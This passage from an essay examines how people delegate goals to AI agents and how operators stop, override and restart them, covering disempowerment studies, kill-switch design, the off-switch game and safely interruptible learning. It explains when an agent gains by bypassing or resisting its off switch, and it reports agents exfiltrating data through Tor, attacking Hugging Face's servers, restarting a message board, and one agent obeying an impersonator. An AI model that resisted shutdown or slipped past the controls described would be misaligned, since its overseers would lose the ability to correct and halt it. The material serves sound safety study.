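Experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI access at random. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask a language model for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Other participants rated the five-idea group's stories about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than those written without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

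*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalyses earlier experiments and finds the same pattern. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT came up with the same name independently, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The researchers classed only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas as unique, compared with all of the ideas from an unaided group.

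This is good evidence that a shared source of options narrows what people choose. That narrowing could matter a great deal to the manufacturer. If its competitors ask the same model the same question, they may all move their orders to the same cheap steelmaker, which will then raise its prices or run out of steel.

The study is not evidence that anyone stopped forming goals. The researchers set the goal, the tasks took minutes, and the participants had no stake in the result. People can also use unoriginal methods to pursue goals that are entirely their own, as most do when they buy a house.

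### Delegated decisions in real conversations

The largest body of data on people who hand over the choice itself comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude over one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, value judgements are not authentically their own, or actions don't match their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure him into ranking jobs above wildlife when those aren't his real priorities. Or he might be short of time and send in a comment it drafted that doesn't state his position.

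The third kind, which the paper calls action distortion, comes closest to the passivity that critics fear. Typically, the user asks what to say to a partner or an employer, the assistant writes the whole message, and the user answers "perfect" and comes back for the next instruction. Some users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers.

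Severe cases were rare. A smaller Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment.

| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
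| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions were actually distorted | 0.018%, or about 270 conversations |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

Sharma and colleagues treat the figures for actual distortion as a lower bound, since a user who regrets a decision has little reason to tell the assistant. The ratings are also less precise than the decimals suggest. Claude's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that would count "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Anthropic employees led the work, and the company's model rated the company's own product.

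Work-like conversations came out best in the table, but the ratings would probably miss a purchasing manager who let an agent settle questions of value. The rating guide gives "none" to help with technical tasks, and a purchasing strategy looks technical, even though it involves deciding how much a low price matters against reliable delivery, or whether to keep a local supplier that has been loyal for twenty years. The researchers could also see only single conversations, whereas the manager's loss of direction took a year.

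In conversations that users chose to send in as feedback, moderate and severe cases of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The mix of people sending feedback may have changed, so this isn't firm evidence of a trend. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use such approval to train their models, and when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for training, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. An assistant trained to please may learn to decide for people because they like it, at least at the time.

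### AI research as a test case

Staff at AI companies delegate more to agents than almost anyone else, and they are experts with strong opinions about their work. If they are losing control of its direction, most other users probably will too.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work, using internal records such as Slack messages.

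So the word "leads" is misleading about who sets the direction. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, and a company could reach 100% at that level with people choosing every project. Only at AL5 would the system identify the problem and decide what work it requires, and Anthropic reports no area of its research at AL5. The 26% measures how much execution people have handed over. That is still relevant to direction, because about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and automated monitoring passed only about 50 cases a week to a person. With so little human attention per agent, any direction people give has to come mainly from their prompts.

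OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people "still set our research priorities", judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The company sorted what its agents wrote by type of task, using an Epoch AI scheme with a separate category for deciding what to work on, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

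The interventions are decent evidence that researchers have not become passive. The share of planning is weaker evidence, because the company counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. A recommendation to drop one line of research and start another fits in a sentence, while the code that follows may run to thousands of lines, so an agent could propose every new project at OpenAI and planning would still be a tiny fraction of its output. Knowing where the projects that people approved came from would be more informative, but the company hasn't published that.

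Users may gradually stop setting the direction of their work. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with a human researcher's. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A researcher who knows this has good reason to accept the model's suggestion at any given step. But a research programme is largely a series of such steps, so a series of reasonable decisions could lead her in a direction she never chose. Anthropic still counts choosing which problems matter as a human strength.

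All these figures come from companies measuring themselves. That could change at Anthropic, which plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to internal systems and data as its employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from single users to whole societies. Their argument has six main premises:

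1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that needs its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them content.
3. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI wherever AI does the job better or more cheaply.
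4. As these systems come to need people less, both kinds of human influence weaken.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, for instance.
6. Eventually people can't win their influence back, and this permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe even if most of them were still alive.

This can happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in capability. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest it might begin with teams of people and AI competing against people working alone, long before agents compete with people directly. If the teams win because they are faster, and the people in them mostly accept what the AI proposes, important work will drift away from human values while humans are still officially doing it. The manufacturer with the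 passive manager might well beat a rival whose manager thinks for herself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this type assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold. In the version in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. People in that position tend to strike, riot and vote governments out, and companies sell little to customers who have no income. Such a crisis might stop the spread of AI or bring disaster sooner, but it wouldn't be gradual. Defenders of these accounts can answer that people could lose their influence while living comfortably on generous state payments, and so never have a reason to riot.

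The fourth premise is also open to objection. People who stop working don't automatically lose their votes or their shares, and each of them could have an AI adviser that can interpret the tax code and warn them when a new law would hurt them. With good enough advisers, citizens might have more influence than they do now. I find this objection the most interesting because it depends on how individual users behave. The manager's story begins with an adviser that drafts the options. The objection is strong if people with advisers keep forming their own goals, but the advisers are part of the problem if people stop doing so.

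The sixth premise has the least support. Societies have taken power back from entrenched rulers before, and nobody has shown that they couldn't take it back from institutions run largely by AI. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection, along with regulation and international coordination. Their argument is a good reason to watch for the early steps, but it can't be turned into a numerical forecast.

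### Delegation as freedom

Many users would describe the same developments differently. A manager who no longer compares freight quotes has time to ask whether the company should be making steel brackets at all. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this view. They don't count someone as disempowered if he has lost the skill of navigating by the stars but can still go where he wants with satellite navigation. They also don't object to deference itself, provided that it leaves a person's beliefs accurate and her actions in line with her values.

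In one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, people keep control of a company's direction while AI does the rest, and a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's data on Claude Code offer some support for this. Users who knew more about their subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, and people in other occupations completed coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. A biologist who can now build the program she wants has gained considerable control over the direction of her work. But if delegation works better for people who know their subject, and years of delegating erode that knowledge, as some research on supervisors suggests, the benefit may not last.

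The more familiar split between "augmentation", where AI works with a person, and "automation", where it does the task directly, doesn't measure who set the goal. In February 2025, 57% of Claude's use was augmentation and 43% was automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic reported that in January 2026 augmentation was still just over half of conversations in the consumer product, while automation dominated among businesses that build Claude into their own software. A user can know exactly what she wants and delegate the whole task, or go back and forth with a chatbot for an hour because she has no idea what she wants.

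The two views do predict different things about the manager:

| Observation | If she has become passive | If delegation has freed her |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies she proposes before seeing the agent's list | Fewer each year | As many or more, and more ambitious |
| What she picks when the order of the list changes | Whatever is at the top | The same strategy, wherever it is |
| What happens when the agent is off for one planning round | She has no proposals, or repeats last year's | She has proposals, though less polished |
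| Her reasons for the current strategy | The agent's reasons | Reasons that refer to things the agent didn't know |

The second row is the easiest to test. The company could have the agent draw up three strategies for each decision and show them in random order with the scores hidden. If the manager judges them on their merits, she should pick the first one listed about a third of the time. If she picks it in at least 9 of 12 decisions, something other than merit is probably influencing her, because the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 260. The test can reveal that she is passive, but it can't prove that she is active, because she would still be choosing from the agent's list.

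A researcher could test whether people who plan with an AI agent stop forming their own goals by randomly assigning managers at many companies to plan with or without one for a year. At intervals, all the managers would write down their aims without an agent's help, and judges who didn't know which group a manager was in would rate the aims for number, ambition and variety. No published study of this kind seems to exist, so the claim that users stop forming goals is still a plausible guess.

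### Asking for the user's goals first

The obvious remedy is to reverse the first two steps. Before the agent shows the manager any strategy, it asks what she wants to achieve, what she would refuse to give up, and what she would try if she had to decide alone. It then works on her ideas before adding its own, and labels which ideas are hers and which are its own. This takes her ten minutes and leaves a record of where each strategy came from, which the company would need for any of the tests above.

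The closest experiment is in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which 199 people chose ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, and others had to ask for its suggestion or wait for it. These designs reduced but didn't eliminate the tendency to accept wrong suggestions, compared with designs that displayed the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding about thumbs-up ratings. A company that sells agents will lose some customers if it makes users think first, so it has little incentive to make such designs the default.

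The experiment was about correct answers to small questions, and its results may not apply to setting goals. A manager could also learn to type "reduce costs" into the box every January without thinking. Asking for goals works better if somebody reads the answers, such as a finance director who asks why this year's goals match last year's.

Ignjatović Pertini and Vujko propose mandatory points at which people validate AI decisions, and a questionnaire that a company would repeat every three or six months. The questionnaire scores how involved people are, how much authority the AI has, and how visible its decisions are, then averages the three scores. Nobody has tested either idea, and the average can fall when people take authority back from the AI, even though a lower average is supposed to mean that things have got worse. For example, a company that scores 2 for involvement, 5 for AI authority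 and 2 for visibility has an average of 3. If it reduces the AI's authority to 2, the average falls to 2. To avoid this, the company would need to reverse the authority score before averaging.

Companies can also widen the list. Above its three strategies, the agent could state what it had no access to, such as the engineering drawings. The manager could ask the engineers or a different model the same question before she looks at the ranking. Once a year she could run a planning round without the agent and compare the results. That round will often produce a worse plan, and a company under pressure will be tempted to skip it, especially if the agent's record is good.

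## How an override or stop works in practice

Goals, limits and approval gates come before an agent acts. When they fail, people have to intervene while it is running. Someone must notice the problem, and someone with authority must decide how to respond. The command must reach every place where the activity runs and leave the system in a safe state, in which neither it nor anything that depends on it does further harm. People then reverse what they can and decide when the agent may run again.

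AISI's cyber exercise of July 2026 illustrates the early part of this sequence. According to AISI, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It then declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access. The agents had taken their first unsanctioned action three days earlier, so most of the delay came before detection.

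### Two hundred orders of bolts

Suppose a fault makes the manufacturer's purchasing agent order the same $300 box of bolts over and over, 20 times a minute, and that a software update has disabled the spending caps. The manager takes five minutes to notice. She needs another three to reach the IT manager and agree to stop the agent, and his command takes two minutes to work. If *r* is the number of orders per minute, then

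orders sent = *r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect) = 20 × (5 + 3 + 2) = 200.

The company has now ordered $60,000 worth of bolts, and stopping the agent cancels none of them.

A minute saved at any stage prevents 20 orders, so the company should start with the minutes that cost least.

| Change | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min | 3 min | 2 min | 200 |
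| The ordering system can block the agent's account instantly | 5 min | 3 min | 0 | 160 |
| Whoever sees the trouble may stop the agent without asking | 5 min | 0 | 2 min | 140 |
| An alarm tells the manager when orders come too fast | 1 min | 3 min | 2 min | 120 |
| All three changes | 1 min | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Software blocks the account after ten orders in a minute | 30 sec | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The decision is the cheapest stage to shorten, because a rule to stop the agent first and phone afterwards needs no new equipment. The rule will cause some needless stops, but for this agent a needless stop means some bolts arrive an hour late. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows the same principle, though an agent placing 20 orders a minute would place another 600 in that time.

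Noticing the fault sooner saves more, and it is fairly easy here because software can count orders. Subtle faults are harder to notice. If the agent bought the wrong grade of steel once a day, no alarm based on how fast it places orders would go off, and the manager might not find out for weeks.

Even if a seller truthfully says that its stop button works immediately, the manufacturer's agent would still place 160 orders, because eight of the ten minutes pass before anyone presses it. A more useful measure is how many unwanted actions the company can tolerate. If that number is *N* and the agent takes *r* actions a minute, the whole sequence has to fit into *N* / *r* minutes. For ten orders at 20 a minute, that is 30 seconds, which is too short for people to notice, confer and act.

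The company could instead slow the agent down. In his study of how the law handles stopping, Perez points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that time short enough to be safe. If the ordering system accepted only one order a minute, the slow human stop would also let through just ten orders. This limit would not hinder a company that normally places five small orders a week.

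### Grades of intervention

The IT manager doesn't have to choose between leaving the agent alone and shutting it down.

| Intervention | What it means for the purchasing agent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The manager tells it to stop buying bolts and go on with steel | Everything else, including the fault if the agent misreads her |
| Slow | The ordering system accepts one order an hour | The fault, at a lower cost |
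| Pause | It finishes its current step and starts no new one | Its accounts, its memory and any orders in the queue |
| Isolate | It loses its ordering account and its email | A running program that may try other routes |
| Terminate | IT staff end the program and all its helpers and revoke their credentials | Orders already sent |
| Revert | Staff withdraw orders and restore records | Whatever the suppliers refuse to take back |

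Milder interventions are easier to justify on weak evidence. A vague suspicion is enough to justify a pause because pausing does little harm, while terminating the agent may lose a week of unfinished negotiations. But redirecting the agent works only if it follows the new instructions, while the ordering system can enforce a slower rate whatever the agent does.

The report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls this whole set of powers "interruptibility". It asks that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. It divides the work in three:

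- Developers build the shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, with ways to redirect it mid-task and to step up gradually from slowing it to ending it.
- Deployers decide how serious a problem must be to justify each kind of intervention.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, reverses its effects there when necessary.

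This division is sensible, and it corrects the common assumption that a developer need only supply an off switch. However, it does not cover actions that have already taken effect in another company's systems. Once a steel supplier has accepted an order, neither the manufacturer nor its platform provider can reverse it without the supplier's agreement.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

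People have been stopping dangerous machines for a long time, and Perez compares AI agents with three older cases.

An escalator's stop button is one of the simplest overrides. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

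The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This suggests that the earlier delay had little to do with the button, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, especially after so much publicity. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone there too.

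Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause an accident. A reactor may hold hot, pressurized material halfway through a reaction, and if someone suddenly cuts the power, the reaction can run out of control or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence, and automatic systems take it to a defined safe state when an instrument reading crosses a threshold. The worker who first sees the danger may not know the safe sequence, which makes it hard to decide who should have the authority to stop the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

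Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so when a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver gets a message and can carry on to the next platform. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it. An AI agent's operator likewise needs confirmation that the agent has received a stop command, because a button that turns red may show only that the command was sent.

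An AI agent can present all of these difficulties at once. It may need an orderly shutdown, and several companies may each control only part of it. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, a capable agent might also work around the stop.

### Where to cut the connection

The purchasing agent is spread across several systems. The model runs on its provider's servers, the program that turns the model's text into actions may run on a cloud company's computers, and the ordering system belongs to the manufacturer. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent like this, but at each one, something can continue after the halt.

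| Place | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong or continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or find another tool |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program runs on, with requests already sent |
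| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Present export controls govern who buys chips, not what they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may corrupt the logs, and outside effects remain |

Another place to intervene in the Hugging Face incident was the shared software repository through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages. Closing it would have cut the agents off from one another without stopping any of them.

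The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, advises that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. As Gulf News summarises the guidance, an emergency control may need to do more than stop the agent's own program. It may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

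Cutting off both the model and the network makes sense because a purchasing program that gets no new instructions from the model may still send 30 orders waiting in its queue. Cutting the network connection stops those orders too. The NCSC also recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Staff can then break the connection between two machines more easily, without shutting down everything else on them.

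Staff must also withdraw every means of access the agent has. The NCSC's list includes API keys, which are codes that let one program use another, and sessions where the agent is already logged in. If the IT manager changes a password but leaves such a session open, the agent may keep placing orders.

Expiring credentials provide a backup way to stop an agent. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the purchasing agent's credential lasts five minutes and the IT manager refuses to renew it, the agent can place at most 100 more orders at 20 a minute, even if no other command reaches it. British railways used a similar default in 1898. A driver who ran over a warning detonator had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume danger.

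A stop command also needs a check on who is giving it. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A competitor could use the same trick to halt the manufacturer's purchasing. The ordering system, not the agent, should therefore verify that a stop comes from someone entitled to give it. The check can be light for a pause that anyone can quickly undo.

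### Stopped is not the same as safe

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night a locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, its electrical breakers. With the locomotive off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the parked train rolled down into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people.

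Stopping an AI agent can also create a dangerous situation. Suppose the manager has approved a change of steel supplier, and the purchasing agent has cancelled the old contract but not yet signed the new one. If the IT manager ends the program at that moment, the factory has no supplier. Letting the agent finish both steps before it pauses would be safer, unless the steps themselves are the problem. Better still, the company can require the agent to sign the new contract before it cancels the old one, so that a stop at any point leaves at least one contract in force.

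Machinery standards distinguish a stop that cuts power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting power. The manufacturer needs both kinds of stop. To stop the runaway bolt orders, it should block the account immediately. For a stop during a change of supplier, it should have a short written procedure that covers which step to complete, which helpers to end, which deliveries must continue and which logs to copy first.

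### Undoing the orders

The suppliers now have the 200 orders for bolts. Suppose 140 suppliers have not yet accepted and let the company withdraw without charge. Another 50 charge a 15% cancellation fee, $2,250 in total. The last ten orders have shipped and can't be returned, so the company pays $3,000 for bolts it doesn't need. If each order takes an employee five minutes to sort out, the job takes 16 hours 40 minutes, while the agent placed the orders in ten minutes. The employee must also avoid cancelling the one order for bolts that the factory did need.

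It is much cheaper to hold orders for a while before they become final. Perez suggests such a delay for some actions: a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or software could keep deleted files recoverable. If the whole stop takes *T* minutes and the ordering system holds every order for *h* minutes, then

orders that reach suppliers = *r* × (*T* − *h*), or none if *h* is at least *T*.

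A four-minute hold still lets 120 orders out, while a 15-minute hold lets none out, as long as the stop also freezes the queue. Nobody at the factory would notice bolts arriving 15 minutes later, but a hospital would notice the same delay in a blood order. Perez would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies waiting, with exceptions where the delay is itself dangerous.

According to the Singapore report, Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks" that bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. This would help with the two contracts, at least in the company's own records, but it could not force a supplier to reinstate a contract or erase what someone had already read in an email.

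### Starting again

In July, OpenAI's agents had a new message board running the day after testing resumed, which shows the danger of restarting too early.

Aviation regulators handle restarts more carefully. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, so they could stop safely. The order set no date for the fleet's return. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. The response also included new pilot training and a fresh certification.

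The manufacturer could write similar conditions on one page. The agent stays off until IT staff know why it repeated the order and why the caps failed, have tested the repaired caps with dummy orders, and have confirmed that nothing is left in any queue. Purchasing staff must also have accounted for all 200 orders. The manager and the IT manager then both sign, and for the first day the ordering system accepts only one order an hour. Gulf News advises companies to agree beforehand on who may approve a restart, which is wise because the production manager will need bolts and may push to restart early.

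Few companies seem ready to stop a running agent. Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut one down in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting such gaps. Some of those organisations may have an untested switch that would work, but they don't know how long it would take.

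Perez had language models from two rival laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In roughly 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked somebody with clear legal authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. The 80% figure overstates how often stops fail, because a database of harms seldom includes cases in which a prompt stop prevented harm. The study is better evidence of what tends to be missing when harm does occur.

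### When other services depend on the model

A stop aimed at one system can disable others that were working well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable.

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order about foreign access, and it did not fully restore them until 1 July. One had been publicly available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their work for a year would do far more damage.

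The usual advice is to list every process that uses AI, find out which provider each one depends on and prepare an alternative. ITPro adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. An alternative from another seller may not help, because two purchasing agents with different brand names can run on the same model. The manufacturer has nine days of steel in stock, so a person ordering by phone can replace the agent, provided the company still employs someone who knows how to buy steel.

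Hospitals and waterworks have little time to restore service after an AI system is stopped. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power from the desalination plants that provide most of its drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or keeping water flowing. This would cost much less than duplicating the whole service. Operators would also have less reason to hesitate before stopping an agent if they knew the water would keep running.

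### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it can't switch off copies that other people run. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down", Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro. In an interview with IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared a universal off switch to shutting down the internet.

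Rebholz recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. The second measure has worked at least once. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents attacking it before it knew they were OpenAI's. The agents had been inside its servers for about two days by then, but Hugging Face did not have to find the model or rely on anyone to shut it down.

Protecting everyone else takes cooperation. After the Conficker worm began spreading across the world's computers in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", according to a review of the effort quoted by Perez. Cloud companies, banks and software registries would be in the same position if a copy of a model ran away. Each could block the copy from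 its own services, but the copy could keep using the services of any that didn't.

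## Whether an AI system will accept being overridden

An AI agent could try to avoid being switched off even if it had no survival instinct. Suppose the purchasing agent reads in its email that the IT manager plans to switch it off on Friday, when half the contracts will still need renegotiating. Once it is off, it can't save the company any more money. If it persuades him to wait a month, it will probably save more than it could by getting a concession from any supplier before Friday.

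The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, because an agent that is off can seldom do anything to reach it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley adds that the problem arises only for an agent that can take account of a possible shutdown and can interfere with it. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero can do neither, so people alone decide whether it shuts down. Words such as "prefer" describe a pattern of choices here, and the argument doesn't assume that the agent feels anything.

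An agent that has a reason to avoid being stopped may still allow it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying on can help one while damaging another. A purchasing agent that also gives weight to the manager's wishes damages that goal when it defies her. To predict what it will do, one has to know its goals and how it weighs them.

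### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would do better by letting a person stop it. In the paper's model, the agent moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent tries to maximise the benefit to the person, but it isn't sure what would benefit her.

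Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a switch to an untried steel firm. It puts the chance that this is worth +10 to the company at 0.8, and the chance that it is worth −20 at 0.2. Being switched off is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it waits for a manager who knows which case is the real one, she approves the good switch and blocks the bad one:

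0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is worth twice as much because the human's answer contains information the agent lacks. An agent that cares only about her benefit therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

Now suppose she errs with probability *e* in either direction, blocking good switches and approving bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

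This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2, so the agent does better by going ahead without her.

Real reviewers make one kind of error more often than the other. In Anthropic's trial, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the manager caught bad switches at the same rate and never blocked a good one, waiting would be worth about 4.5, slightly more than acting. If she also blocked 7% of the good ones, it would fall just below 4. So in this model the agent has more reason to bypass a careful manager who raises too many false alarms than one who approves almost everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

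The agent's own confidence matters as much as the manager's skill. With the same payoffs, the error rate it can tolerate shrinks quickly as it becomes surer that the switch is good:

| Agent's confidence that the switch is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | None |

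An agent that is certain of its goal, and certain that an action serves it, can learn nothing from the manager's answer. To the agent, waiting for her answer is as good as acting if she never makes a mistake, and worse otherwise. This is harmless when the agent is right, but when it is wrong, it has no reason to accept the correction it needs.

An agent that doubts its overseer may bypass her even when it is quite unsure of its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which they say should not offer the child an off switch. That seems right, but the agent relies on its own estimate of the overseer's reliability, so it will treat a competent manager the same way if it underrates her.

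Hadfield-Menell and colleagues favour building agents that remain unsure of what people want. But they show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Their result also depends on the person being the agent's only source of information about the goal. If the agent could find out about the steel firm some other way, it might disable the switch, look up the answer and decide for itself. An agent that keeps learning tends to move down the table, towards the rows where it tolerates fewer mistakes. Finally, the argument assumes that the agent works for the person's benefit. An agent that pursues lower supply costs for their own sake gains nothing from hearing that she disapproves.

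### Learning from repeated interruptions

Even an agent that has never reasoned about its off switch can learn to avoid situations in which people use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so half its trips earn nothing. A trip is then worth about 0.5 on average, less than the robot earns by sorting, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that. With a different layout, it might have learned to disable its off switch.

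Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption look like the robot's own choice instead of a feature of the world, and to use a learning rule that ignores forced choices. They compared two standard rules that keep a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. Sarsa updates its estimate using the robot's next action, so a forced stop lowers the estimate. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot took it, so the stop has no lasting effect on the estimate. They proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" and that Sarsa becomes so only after a small change. In the long run, a safely interruptible learner behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

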